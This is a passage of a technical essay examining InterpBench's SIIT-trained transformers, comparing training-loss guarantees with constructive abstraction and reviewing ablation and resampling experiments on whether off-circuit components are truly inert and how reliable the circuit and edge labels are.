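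Gupta writes that SIIT adds "exactly the condition missing" from IIT. SIIT does add interventions on the right components, but it only sets a component to values it takes on some input in the dataset, whereas Beckers and Halpern let an intervention set a variable to any value in its range. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the same distinction between interchange interventions and "hard" interventions, which can set any value.

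Component B in the first section's toy model, for example, writes 1 on every input, so swapping its activation between inputs can't raise the strictness loss, but fixing it at 0 changes the output on input 1 from 5 to 4. With 3x as the only high-level variable, B is off-circuit yet still affects the output, so the high-level model is not a constructive abstraction of that network, and no amount of SIIT would reveal this. When Gupta and colleagues replace activations with zeros, they do find off-circuit components that matter.

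Gupta's own counterexample to IIT seems to be of this type. In a network with two hidden units, one is aligned with the only high-level variable, but intervening on the other flips the answer. Suppose both units depend only on the input, and the answer depends only on these units. By the argument about reversed roles above, zero IIT loss then guarantees that no value the second unit takes on the data can flip the answer. Only a value that never occurs on the data can, and SIIT never uses such values. For instance, suppose the first unit outputs +1 or −1, the second always outputs 0, and the answer is the sign of their sum. Fixing the second unit at 5 makes every answer positive, but swapping in its value from another input only replaces 0 with 0. Gupta's counterexample therefore refutes Geiger and colleagues' claim, but the strictness loss would be zero on it too.

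This doesn't mean that SIIT should use arbitrary values. All components write to the same residual stream, so an arbitrary vector from an idle head would corrupt whatever later components read. Even a compiled Tracr model would fail such a test unless each component were limited to values its own weights can produce. Taken literally, the condition is that nothing an off-circuit component could write affects the result. This nearly amounts to requiring that the component have no working connection to the output, and almost no trained network would meet that requirement.

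A defender of SIIT could reply that Beckers and Halpern let the modeller choose the range of each variable, so we could restrict each component to the values it takes on the data. A constant component would then have only one possible value, and the objection about constants would disappear. This reply is fairly good, but the ranges would have to include more than the values seen on ordinary data, because a swap in an early layer can make later components output values they never output on an unmodified input.

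Even so, a gap would remain, because SIIT takes all the swapped values from one source, while constructive abstraction would allow a different source for each component. In a third constructed example, an aligned component A and two off-circuit components B and C all write x. The output step returns A's value unless all three values differ, in which case it returns 0. An interchange with one source can produce at most two different values, so the losses are all zero, even with the subset version. But if the base input is 1, taking B's value from source input 2 and C's from source input 3 gives 0 instead of 1. It's hard to see why gradient descent would produce such a network, and a loss with several sources would be easy to write. *Finding Alignments* already defines interchange interventions in a way that allows several sources.

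### What exactly zero loss would establish

Suppose each loss is exactly zero on every pair of inputs in the dataset, for every choice of components that the loss can make. The behaviour loss then guarantees correct answers on those inputs. The other guarantees compare with constructive abstraction as follows:

| Condition | Components an intervention may change | Values it may use | What must match |
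|---|---|---|---|
| Zero IIT loss | Those aligned with one high-level variable | Values from one source | The output |
| Zero strictness loss, single-node version | One off-circuit component | Its value on one source | The output |
| Zero strictness loss, subset version | Any set of off-circuit components | Values from one source | The output |
| Constructive abstraction | Any set with a high-level counterpart | Any values in their ranges | Every high-level variable |

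For a benchmark, the third row is probably the most useful guarantee. It means no off-circuit component, alone or with others, carries input-specific information that the network needs for its answer. This rules out both the cancelling components and the majority vote. The single-node version rules out only the cancelling components. Gupta and colleagues used this version for the 16 models they evaluated.

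With zero training loss, swapping an off-circuit component can still change what an aligned component writes, as long as the output stays the same. Constructive abstraction forbids any such change that alters the value of a high-level variable. None of the losses compares intermediate values or involves replacing what a single connection carries.

### What finite training loses

Training stops well short of zero loss. On classification tasks, the loss can't reach zero, because cross-entropy is zero only when the network gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, and finite logits never produce that. The evaluated models reached 100% IIA and SIIA, but off-circuit components can still shift the logits without lowering these scores, as long as the top answer stays the same.

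Shifts too small to change the answer individually can add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, and swapping any one of six off-circuit components reduces the lead by 1. Each swap alone leaves the answer unchanged, so SIIA is 100%, but swapping all six changes the answer. The subset version would swap all six in only one draw out of 64. For tasks that output a number, Gupta and colleagues count a swap as having an effect only if the output moves by at least 0.05. Ten components could each move it by 0.04 without counting, and together move it by 0.4, which is a lot when the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1. With a loss of exactly zero, no single swap could move the output at all, so there would be no small shifts to add up.

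The guarantee also requires testing all pairs of inputs. Geiger and colleagues note that the number of pairs is usually so large that researchers evaluate a random sample. Even the smallest InterpBench training sets, with 20,000 inputs, have 400 million ordered pairs. If a component passes 512 random swaps, the size of one training batch, its true failure rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. With 4,000 swaps, the bound falls below 0.1%. These bounds are somewhat optimistic for InterpBench, because training continued until the model passed the validation test, and a model tested many times may eventually pass by luck.

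Finally, if two components of a 10-component transformer are aligned, as in the program that computes fractions of "x", the other eight form 255 non-empty sets. The single-node version tests only eight of them. The subset version can draw any of them, but its final SIIA is an average over random draws, so a rarely drawn set could fail without lowering it much. Testing every set separately would take little compute for a model this small. With a thousand input pairs per set, it would take 255,000 runs with a swap, which is fewer runs than a few passes through one of the larger training sets.

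## Experiments that ablate one component at a time

Since no real training run reaches zero loss, the trained models have to be tested. Gupta and colleagues swapped each component in turn and recorded how often the output changed. For each of the 16 RASP tasks, they compared the compiled Tracr model, the SIIT model, and an IIT model trained the same way but with a strictness weight of 0. By design, the two trained models differ only in the strictness penalty, so comparing them tests the penalty's effect fairly directly.

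### Node effect and normalised KL divergence

Node effect is the share of base and source pairs on which intervening on one component changes the output. In the notation used for the losses, with V now standing for a component of the transformer T, a single pair scores:

effect = 1 if I(T, b, s, V) ≠ y_b, and 0 otherwise

The node effect is the average of these scores over a test set. An output counts as changed if the predicted class is different on classification tasks, or if the value differs by at least 0.05 on the two regression tasks.

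An off-circuit component should have an effect near 0, but an aligned component can have an effect well below 1. If the task is to remove repeated tokens, swapping a variable in the high-level model often doesn't change the answer, so the transformer's answer shouldn't change either. Gupta and colleagues therefore expect each aligned component to have about the same effect as its counterpart in the Tracr model.

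Node effect misses any change that leaves the top answer in place. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues add a finer measure based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. When there is a single correct answer, it usually reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Writing D for the distance from the correct answer on the base input:

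normalised KL = (D after the swap − D on the base) / (D on the source − D on the base)

A value of 0 means the swap did nothing, and a value of 1 means the swap moved the model as far from the correct answer as running it entirely on the source would. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on the base, 0.90 after a swap and 0.01 on the source. The three distances are about 0.01, 0.11 and 4.61, so the normalised KL is about 0.02. The node effect for this pair is 0, because the correct answer is still the most probable.

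### With and without the penalty

Many off-circuit components have large effects under IIT. Gupta and colleagues plotted node effects for seven randomly chosen tasks, and the off-circuit effects were consistently high in the IIT models and low in the Tracr and SIIT models. A second plot, covering all 16 tasks, compares each component's effect in the IIT model with its effect in the SIIT model. Several off-circuit components have large effects under IIT but almost none under SIIT. Gupta recalls predicting such "leaky" models and says Garriga-Alonso was sceptical at first. The IIT loss allows these leaks because off-circuit contributions can cancel out when nobody intervenes on them.

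Normalised KL shows a similar pattern on five randomly chosen classification tasks. The values for circuit and off-circuit components separate clearly in the Tracr and SIIT models but not in most of the IIT models. The SIIT values don't match the Tracr values exactly, but there is little reason to expect them to, since Tracr only sets the weights so that the right answer comes first and doesn't minimise cross-entropy. Gupta and colleagues give the IIT results only as plots, so it is hard to tell how many components leak or by how much. The finding that SIIT separates the components more clearly than IIT still seems reliable, because it recurs across tasks and the strictness loss targets this behaviour.

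Gupta and colleagues tabulate the SIIT results in full. The median off-circuit effect is 0.00 on every task, and the largest also rounds to 0.00 on 12 of the 16. The table below shows the other four tasks, two more that matter later in this section, and the indirect-object model. The numbers in brackets are the paper's case numbers for the tasks.

| Task | Aligned components, interchange | Largest off-circuit effect, interchange | Aligned components, mean ablation | Largest off-circuit effect, mean ablation |
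|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (3) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.09 |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens (4) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.00 |
| Identity (8) | 0.00–1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.79 | 0.01 |
| Rare, common or frequent tokens (18) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.01 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (19) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24–0.39 | 0.00 |
| Extract unique tokens (21) | 0.13–1.00 | 0.04 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.04 |
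| Indirect object identification | 0.48–1.00 | 0.001 | 0.38–0.99 | 0.00 |

On every task except the identity task, each aligned component has a larger effect than any off-circuit component. The two groups are closest in case 21, where the weakest aligned component scores 0.13 and the strongest off-circuit component scores 0.04.

The effects of 0.09 and 0.04 are small but puzzling, because training was supposed to continue until SIIA reached 100% on the validation set. A component whose swaps change the output 9% of the time would pass 512 random swaps with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so luck can't explain it. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The final validation may never have tested these components, if the original code computed SIIA, like IIA, for only one component per batch. For case 3, a regression task, the validation may also have tolerated shifts larger than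 0.05. Case 3 had by far the highest strictness weight, which suggests that its off-circuit components were hard to suppress.

### Replacing activations by their averages

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with mean ablation, still on one component at a time, and again almost no component outside the circuit had an effect.

Mean ablation is a partly independent check because SIIT never trains on averages. A component's average activation may be a value it never produces, so a network could learn to ignore every swap between real activations and still fail when the average is substituted. These networks apparently don't fail this way, at least when only one component changes.

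The check is only partly independent because the strictness loss pushes off-circuit components towards producing the same output on every input. Mean ablation changes almost nothing when a component's output is already close to its average. So the agreement provides new evidence only about components whose output varies considerably without affecting later components. Gupta and colleagues don't separate these from the nearly constant ones.

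The four nonzero maxima on the RASP tasks are also identical to two decimals under both interventions, although most aligned components have very different effects under the two. This may be a coincidence, since four small rounded numbers can easily agree, but I would not treat each matching pair as two separate measurements.

Aligned components score lower under mean ablation because replacing the real value with an average tends to make the model give the same answer for every input, and that answer is sometimes right. On the task of deciding whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, the aligned component's effect under mean ablation is 0.56, about what a fixed answer would produce. Its effect under interchange is 1.00, which is surprising for a task with two answers, because about half of all random swaps should leave a given word's answer unchanged. Gupta and colleagues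 may have scored whole sequences in the interchange test, or left out the swaps that should have no effect. Either way, the two sets of scores are probably not on the same scale.

### The same test on GPT-2 small

Gupta and colleagues also measured node effects in GPT-2 small on 10,000 indirect-object sentences, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The separation is far weaker than in the SIIT model for the same task:

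| | SIIT indirect-object model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the circuit | Median 0.99, middle half 0.86–1.00 | Mean 0.028, median 0.014, middle half 0.008–0.024 |
| Components outside it | At most 0.001 | Mean 0.009, median 0.008, middle half 0.007–0.008 |

About a quarter of the components in the published circuit have an effect no larger than that of a typical component outside it. The figures for GPT-2 small leave out the first MLP block, whose effect is 0.999. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP blocks, so the answer key used to grade ACDC doesn't count this one as part of the circuit. A discovery method that includes it would get a lower score, even though it has by far the largest effect of any component.

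Gupta and colleagues take these results as further evidence that the field needs models with known circuits. The case of the first MLP block supports this conclusion well, but the small gap between 0.028 and 0.009 is weaker evidence, for two reasons.

Node effect can miss heads that contribute to the answer in a network with so much redundancy, because swapping one of them may never change the answer. The SIIT model's alignment also treats each layer of four heads as one unit, which would hide any redundancy within a layer.

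Part of the effect outside the circuit may also come from mistakes that GPT-2 small makes without any intervention. The formula compares the output after a swap with the correct answer, so a sentence the model already gets wrong usually adds to the score of every component. Half of the values outside the circuit are between 0.007 and 0.008, which an error rate of roughly 0.7% would produce. If the model does have that error rate, subtracting it would leave averages of about 0.021 inside the circuit and 0.002 outside, a ratio of ten to one instead of three to one, though the two groups would still overlap.

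The comparison also shows that the SIIT models are unrealistic in one way, because their components either matter a great deal or hardly at all. This makes the ground truth clear, but it also makes the circuit easier to find than in a network like GPT-2 small.

### How much the low scores prove

Node effect counts the same output changes that the single-node strictness loss penalises. Low scores on new inputs therefore show that the optimisation succeeded and that the result generalises, but they can't reveal a fault that the loss misses, such as several off-circuit components compensating for one another. At the end of their post, Anders and Garriga-Alonso ask which tests would show that the "unused" components really contribute nothing, and they leave this wider question to future work.

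The threshold also hides some effects. Normalised KL reveals smaller shifts, but Gupta and colleagues plot it for only five tasks, and it doesn't apply to regression. This matters most for case 3, a regression task in which at least one off-circuit component shifts the output by 0.05 or more on 9% of pairs. The same component probably shifts the output by slightly less than 0.05 on many other pairs.

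### A labelled component that does nothing

The identity task, case 8, has the opposite problem, because one of its two labelled components appears to have no effect. The effects of its aligned components range from 0.00 to 1.00, with quartiles at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which is what two components with effects of 0 and 1 would produce. Mean ablation gives the same pattern, with effects of 0 and 0.79.

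The task's history suggests why. Gupta and colleagues described it in the first version of their paper as filling the gaps between tokens with a specified filler, but called it "Identity" in the later version. GPT-4 wrote the program, which presumably contains a step meant to insert the filler but returns its input unchanged. Tracr would compile that step into a component, and the alignment would assign it a place in the new transformer.

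SIIT can't correct such an error. Swapping the useless variable doesn't change the high-level model's output, so the transformer achieves perfect IIA if its own output also stays the same. The training worked, but the component is wrongly labelled as part of the circuit if "circuit" means only components that help carry out the task. A discovery method that correctly leaves the component out will be marked down.

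### Easy tasks

Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the five most robust tasks. Four RASP models have a nonzero off-circuit maximum. Three of them are for tasks in this group, and the fourth is for the faulty identity task. On the other ten tasks, every off-circuit effect is 0.00.

Many of those ten are probably easy to get right. Six of them process each word separately: they abbreviate it, reverse it, alternate its capitals, compare its vowels with its consonants, check whether its length is odd or even, or classify it by its emoji. With a small fixed vocabulary, a single MLP block can store the answers as a lookup table. In eight of the 16 models, the minimum, quartiles and maximum of the aligned components' mean-ablation effects are all equal, as they would be if the circuit had only one component. When the right answer at a position depends only on the token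 there, the model doesn't need attention heads to move information from other positions, so the fact that they go unused is only weak evidence that the training method works.

The five robust tasks are therefore better evidence than the average over all 16. They still support SIIT, since the largest off-circuit effects in the five models are 0.09, 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.04, and every aligned component scores higher than every off-circuit component in the same model. But this evidence covers only five small transformers, and the two largest off-circuit effects in the whole evaluation occur among them.

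The 69 later models would add less evidence than their number suggests, even if someone published node effects for each of their components. Judging by their descriptions, about 40 of them apply a function to each token separately. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which uses InterpBench to test whether language models can explain circuits, traces the labelled components of 84 circuits to the RASP variables they implement. It counts 163 components, about two per circuit.

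## Experiments that ablate everything outside the circuit

Swapping or averaging off-circuit components one at a time almost never changes an SIIT model's output. If these components are inert as a group, replacing them all at once shouldn't change the output either. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the 16 evaluated RASP models, setting all off-circuit components first to their average activations and then to zero. They also zeroed these components one at a time.

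### Zeros and averages on the 16 evaluated models

The two middle columns give the largest share of outputs changed by any single component outside the circuit. The last two give the accuracy after replacing everything outside the circuit.

| Task (case) | One component averaged | One component zeroed | Remainder averaged | Remainder zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (3) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
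| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens (4) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| Identity (8) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| Count words by length (11) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| Trend of numbers (13) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.959 | 0.943 |
| Rare, common or frequent tokens (18) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.949 | 0.913 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (19) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.829 | 0.527 |
| Detect spam (20) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
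| Extract unique tokens (21) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
| Repeat tokens incrementally (26) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Abbreviate words (29) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| Odd or even word length (33) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| Vowels against consonants (34) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.805 | 0.784 |
| Alternate capitals (35) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.915 | 0.989 |
| Classify by emoji (36) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
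| Reverse words (37) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.837 | 0.548 |

Zeroing a single off-circuit component has the largest effect in case 4, where it changes 75% of the outputs for the median component and all of them for the worst. Zeroing an aligned component there changes 82% to 98%. Half of the 16 models have at least one off-circuit component with a measurable effect under zero ablation.

Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit leaves only two models fully accurate. Case 4 keeps about half of its answers, cases 8 and 26 keep under two thirds, and case 3 keeps none.

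For case 3, a regression task, Gupta and colleagues also plotted accuracy at tolerances looser than the usual 0.05. With everything outside the circuit replaced by its average, 28.9% of outputs lie within 0.1 of the original, 84.1% within 0.25 and 98.9% within 0.5. These higher figures don't show that the circuit by itself computes even a rough version of the correct fraction, because that fraction is always between 0 and 1, and a model that always output 0.5 would be within 0.5 of it every time.

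Gupta and colleagues concede that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. For the joint results, they point out that regression is more sensitive than classification and that replacing many activations at once can push a model into unusual states. These possible explanations account for different parts of the table.

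### Constant contributions that act as biases

A component that writes the same vector on every input acts as a bias. Zeroing the component removes this bias, but swapping or averaging its output leaves it in place. This fits the single-component results in case 4, where swapping or averaging an off-circuit component has no measurable effect but zeroing one usually has a large effect. In a regression task, removing a bias that shifts the output by more than 0.05 makes every answer count as changed.

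To see whether the components with large effects were nearly constant, Gupta and colleagues measured the norm (length) of the vector each component writes. They also applied the logit lens, which feeds one component's activation directly into the final output map, and correlated the result with the model's output. Many components correlated with the output, but most off-circuit components with large effects under zero ablation had small norms that varied little. Their example is a head in the last layer of the case 3 model, with an effect of 0.42 and a norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. They could not explain some other components, such as the last MLP block in case 11, with an effect of 0.11 and a normalised norm of 1.33 ± 0.55, and left these for future work.

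This is fairly weak support for the bias explanation. A spread of 0.55 is more than a third of 1.51, so even the example is not obviously constant. The norm also ignores direction. A component that writes (1, 0) on half the inputs and (0, 1) on the other half has a norm of 1 on every input, although its output distinguishes the two halves perfectly.

A more direct test uses the method in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which sets a component to the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. If the remainder supplies only biases, some choice of constants for all its components must restore full accuracy. If even the best constants fail, the model needs something from the remainder that varies with the input.

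Biases cannot explain why mean ablation lowers accuracy. If every off-circuit component wrote the same vector on every input, that vector would also be its mean, and mean ablation would change nothing. So in at least 14 of the 16 models, some off-circuit components vary across inputs, and accuracy drops when all of that variation is removed at once. This counts against Gupta and colleagues' remark that strictness makes these components constant on inputs from the task. The strictness loss allows a component to vary by any amount, provided the output doesn't change.

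The remark could still be correct if the mean ablation averaged over all positions in the sequence. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they averaged each position separately. Suppose an off-circuit head writes 0.1 at the first position, 0.2 at the second and so on, whatever the tokens are. A swap between two inputs leaves these values unchanged, but an average over all positions replaces them with a single number. The head would then be constant across inputs, as the remark says, but mean ablation would still change its output. Checking how the code computes the averages would show whether this is possible.

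### Small shifts that add up

When an experiment ablates everything outside the circuit, shifts that are each too small to count can add up. The case 3 model has eight components outside the circuit, so shifts just under the tolerance of 0.05 could total nearly 0.4, about the size of the errors in the tolerance curve.

Something similar must happen in case 4. Every off-circuit effect rounds to 0.00 under mean ablation, so each is below 0.005. If ablating components together spoiled only the outputs that ablating them singly does, even twenty such components could spoil at most 10% of the outputs, but mean-ablating everything outside the circuit at once spoils 47.5%.

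In classification, small reductions in the correct answer's lead can add up in the same way. This could explain why seven of the eight models with no measurable effect from any single zero ablation still lose accuracy when the whole remainder is zeroed. The word-reversal model's accuracy, for instance, falls to 0.548. The two regression models may do worst because a regression output has no lead to absorb small changes.

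Still, simple addition doesn't explain case 3 very well. If the output were the sum of what the components write, replacing each contribution with its average would leave the average output unchanged. Some outputs would rise and others fall, and we would expect at least a few to stay within 0.05 of where they started, but none did. Either the shifts are all larger than that for some other reason, or later components respond nonlinearly to the averaged activations.

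Redundancy among off-circuit components would produce much the same pattern as accumulated small shifts, and the single-node training of these 16 models doesn't prevent such redundancy. The results in the table fit either explanation. The difference matters for the benchmark because accumulated shifts might be harmless leakage, whereas redundant copies would mean that part of the intended computation happens outside the labelled circuit.

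### Activations outside their usual range

The third explanation, which Gupta and colleagues emphasise for the joint results, is that replacing so many activations at once gives the circuit inputs it has never received. Even one component's average activation can be a value that the component never produces, and the full set of averages is a combination that never occurs in normal use.

Unlike the other two explanations, this one accounts for the model doing noticeably better with zeros than with averages in cases 3, 29 and 35. When abbreviating words, for example, its accuracy is 0.891 with zeros and only 0.741 with averages. Zeros also remove biases, so one would expect them to do at least as much harm as averages. The opposite result is easier to understand if the averages themselves disrupt the circuit.

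Zeroing can give misleading results for aligned components too. In the spam detector, swapping an aligned component changes every output, but zeroing it changes none. This may be because the embedding, which these experiments leave intact, also sends the answer directly to the output. The aligned component would normally override this signal, but with the component zeroed, the embedding's signal would determine the output.

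However, the out-of-range explanation can't be used to defend the claim that the remainder is constant. If the remainder were constant, averaging it position by position would leave every activation unchanged, and so within its usual range. One could also use this explanation to dismiss almost any bad result from replacing activations with averages or zeros. A fairer test would replace the activations of the whole remainder with those the model produces on another input.

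### Resampling the whole remainder

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ten InterpBench models. They were studying how researchers evaluate circuits, and used each model's labelled circuit as a reference. They first converted the labels so that the reference keeps everything its components write, so the test replaces only what the off-circuit components write. For each of 100 test inputs, they took the replacement activations from three other inputs, called donors, one at a time. They compared the circuit's top answer with the intact model's at nine positions, which gives 2,700 comparisons per model.

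The ten references kept between 97.33% and 100% of the intact model's answers, averaging 99.0%. This is much better than most of the results with averages on the original 16 models. It is also good evidence that SIIT can produce a nearly inert remainder, because a single-component test could not have given this result.

However, these ten models differ from the original ones in both training and task, which limits the comparison. All ten come from the later batch, which Gupta and colleagues trained with the subset version of the strictness loss, so training had already swapped many off-circuit components together. All ten are also classification models, while the two worst failures in the original set are regression models. The measure uses only the top answer, so it doesn't detect when the correct answer stays on top with a smaller lead.

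Geng and colleagues chose the ten largest circuits that passed a check on the conversion. The check only compares two ways of running the same circuit, so it shouldn't favour circuits that match the model well. If anything, choosing by size probably made the test harder, because it excluded the many InterpBench models that apply one function to each token. The chosen tasks include reversing a sequence, swapping neighbouring elements and scaling a sequence by its maximum, all of which need information from other positions.

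The lowest score, on task 111, is weaker than it looks. The task is to return the last element of a sequence and fill the rest with zeros. Judging by that description, a circuit that always output zero would be right at eight of nine positions, or 89% of the time. If all the errors fall on the remaining position, the reference gets about 24% of the last elements wrong. Geng and colleagues also tested altered circuits with 75% of the reference's connections replaced by others, and on this task those still kept 90.19% of the answers. On the other tasks where they could make such large changes, the altered circuits kept between 3% and 11%, so high agreement is much more informative on those tasks.

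The results also show that an average over random swaps can understate the effect of resampling everything outside the circuit. The model that reverses a sequence finished training with an SIIA of 99.996%, so about one swap in 25,000 changed its output. When everything outside the circuit was resampled, 2.22% of its answers changed, or one in 45. The two measures may count outputs differently, but the difference is probably this large because training rarely swaps all the components outside the circuit at once. According to the model files that iarcuschin published in *Add new models*, the transformer for task 93 has three layers of four heads, so it has 15 components including its MLP blocks. If four of these are aligned, the subset version swaps all eleven others together in only one draw out of 2,048.

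So the later remainders are nearly, but not completely, inert. Geng and colleagues also used EAP-IG, which estimates from gradients how much each connection matters, to find circuits of the same size as the references. On average, these circuits kept more of the model's answers than the references did on nine of the ten tasks, and as many on the tenth. Since the references already include everything the aligned components write, the improvement probably comes from a few connections that start at off-circuit components.

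### How the replacement changes the verdict on a circuit

The main experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how strongly the choice of replacement affects the judgement of a circuit. They made altered versions of each reference circuit by exchanging anything from one connection to 75% of them, keeping the size the same. They then measured every circuit's faithfulness, or how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, when they replaced everything outside it using resampling, averages or zeros. They judged the ranking from each method by how many answers the circuits kept on separate inputs under resampling.

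The table shows how often the score ranked the reference and an altered circuit in the wrong order. The reference was usually the better of the two, so most of these errors ranked a worse circuit above it.

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence (2) | 1.7% | 1.1% | 36.7% |
| Mirror the first half (58) | 2.8% | 0.6% | 35.0% |
| Swap neighbours at odd positions (93) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 71.7% |
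| Scale by the maximum (97) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Last element, then zeros (111) | 5.0% | 15.6% | 77.2% |
| All ten tasks, pooled | 2.8% | 4.7% | 30.5% |

The errors under resampling were also minor. None reduced agreement by as much as 5 percentage points, whereas about two thirds of the errors under zeros did. In task 93, all 30 of the most heavily altered circuits scored better than the reference under zeros, although they kept only 11% of the model's answers on average, compared with 99.89% for the reference.

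In a quarter of the errors under zero ablation, the worse circuit outscored the better one by more than 48 units on a natural log scale. A gap that large means the better circuit, usually the reference, gave the model's answer a probability close to zero. Zero ablation had made it confidently wrong, so a badly damaged circuit with less confident outputs could easily score higher.

Task 93's reference circuit works almost perfectly when the rest of the model is resampled, but fails badly when the rest is set to zero. The rest of the model can supply biases that the circuit needs without supplying any information about the input. The large effects of zeros in cases 3 and 4 of the original 16 models therefore do not by themselves show that those circuits are wrong.

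The results with averages are less favorable to the original models. The references mostly kept their advantage under averages, except on a few tasks. They might have lost it if replacing a whole remainder with averages generally pushed small transformers into unusual states. This evidence is only suggestive, because Geng and colleagues report rankings under averages, not the accuracy each reference retains, and averages may harm the altered circuits just as much. But it gives some reason to suspect that variation in the remainder matters more in the original models than in the later ones.

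### The missing experiment

The obvious next step is to resample everything outside the circuit at once in the original 16 models. Results from replacing activations with averages can't substitute for this experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, evaluated a published circuit by ablating the connections outside it, and the circuit scored much higher when they used averages than when they used activations from other prompts. The original InterpBench models could therefore do better or worse under joint resampling than they did with averages.

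If cases 3, 4, 8 and 26 returned to nearly full accuracy, the labelled components would be enough for the task, and the losses under averages would come from unusual activations or from averaging over positions. If accuracy stayed low, the remainder would be carrying information about the input that the model needs, and the single-node version would have failed to remove it. It would also be useful to swap random parts of the remainder, because in simple networks IIT already guarantees that swapping the whole remainder succeeds, even if off-circuit components cancel each other out.

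It would also be easy to check how much the training version matters. Case 39, from the later batch, computes the same fraction of "x" tokens as case 3 but on longer sequences, and Gupta and colleagues trained it with the subset version. Resampling the remainder in both models, with the same tolerance of 0.05, would compare the two versions on the task where the original model did worst. Retraining case 3 itself with the subset version would be better, because the difference in sequence length would no longer complicate the comparison.

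## From components to connections: how far the edge labels are fixed

InterpBench supplies a list of connections, or edge labels, for each trained model. These labels are correct only if the model passes information between its components along the same routes as the compiled program. SIIT trains only on swaps of whole components, which don't test those routes directly.

### From the compiled program to a list of connections

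Gupta and colleagues publish the labels for each model in a separate file and write that they have the true circuits "by construction". The file for case 26 is consistent with this, since it is only 654 bytes long and stores the edges of a directed graph using classes from the benchmark's own code. The labels therefore seem to come from the compiled program, not from measurements on the trained transformer. The code presumably replaces each component in the compiled model's graph with the component aligned to it in the trained transformer. Since the alignment keeps every component in its own layer, each compiled connection has a counterpart in the trained transformer.

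For the program that computes running fractions of "x", the embedding feeds both the MLP block and the head, the MLP block feeds the head, and the head feeds the output. That makes four labelled connections, counting the embedding as one source. The transformer from the first section, with two layers of four heads, has 54 connections, so the other 50 should carry nothing needed for the task.

Zero weights guarantee this only in the compiled model. In a trained model, any guarantee about connections has to come indirectly from swapping whole components. This also seems true of the later models, since the settings iarcuschin published for case 121 list a weight for each of the same three losses.

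### Heads and layers as single units

An attention head's query and key inputs determine how much each position attends to the others, and its value input determines what information the head moves. SIIT swaps only the head's output, so a trained model can solve a task through the attention pattern, the values, or both, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose a head has to compute whether any token so far is an "x", and an earlier MLP block has marked each "x" with a 1. The head could attend equally to all positions and average the marks, which gives a positive number whenever there is an "x". The marks then enter through the values. Alternatively, the head could attend to a marked position if there is one, and otherwise to a special start token. If the head's values are 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for the start token, its output is again positive only when there is an "x". Here the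 marks enter through the keys, and the values don't depend on them. Swapping the head's output would give the right answer in both cases.

The discovery methods that Gupta and colleagues tested treat a head's queries, keys and values as separate nodes. Before scoring, Gupta and colleagues merge these nodes in both the discovered circuit and the labels, counting a whole head as included if any of its three parts is. In the small transformer above, 28 of the 54 connections lead into heads. Each of the 28 would be three connections if the parts were kept separate, so merging reduces 110 connections to 54.

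This seems the right choice, because the training doesn't determine which part of a head should receive the information. But a method then gets full credit for reporting that the marks enter through the queries when they enter through the values.

The problem is larger in the indirect-object model, whose alignment assigns each variable to a whole layer of four heads. One connection between two variables stands for 16 connections between heads, and anywhere from one to all 16 may matter. Labels for this model are therefore reliable only at the level of layers. Fortunately, the connection-level scores that Gupta and colleagues published cover only the 16 RASP models.

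### What swaps of whole components settle

Whole-component swaps still provide considerable evidence about connections. In the running-fraction example, two of the ten components are aligned, and 48 of the 54 connections begin or end at one of the other eight. Swapping a component changes what all its outgoing connections carry. If swapping off-circuit components never changes the output, the connections leaving them are dispensable, at least as a group. The connections entering them are dispensable too, since they can affect the output only through those components. So the evidence that the remainder is inert also supports most of the "unlabelled" verdicts, though it has all the weaknesses described in the previous two sections.

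That leaves six connections among the embedding, the two aligned components and the output. Four are on the list, and the other two go directly from the embedding and the MLP block to the output.

The IIT loss constrains these remaining connections to some extent. Suppose the program computes s = a + b in component A and passes it to component B. If B did not read from A and instead recomputed s from the embedding, swapping A would not change B's result, and the output would differ from the high-level model's. If s reached B only through a third component, C, swapping C would change the s that B receives, although it should stay the same in the program. That would raise the IIT loss if C is aligned and the strictness loss if it is not. In a network without redundancy, I therefore expect the trained connections to match the labels fairly closely.

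Redundancy can make this argument fail even when every loss is zero. Suppose a program computes V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + x₂, where each V comes from its own aligned component and the last component reads x₂ directly from the input. In the trained network, each of the three aligned components also writes a copy of x₂. The last component adds the three Vs and the value of x₂ that most of the copies share, and reads nothing from the embedding.

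On the base input, every V is 1 and x₂ is 0. On the source input, every V is 0 and x₂ is 1.

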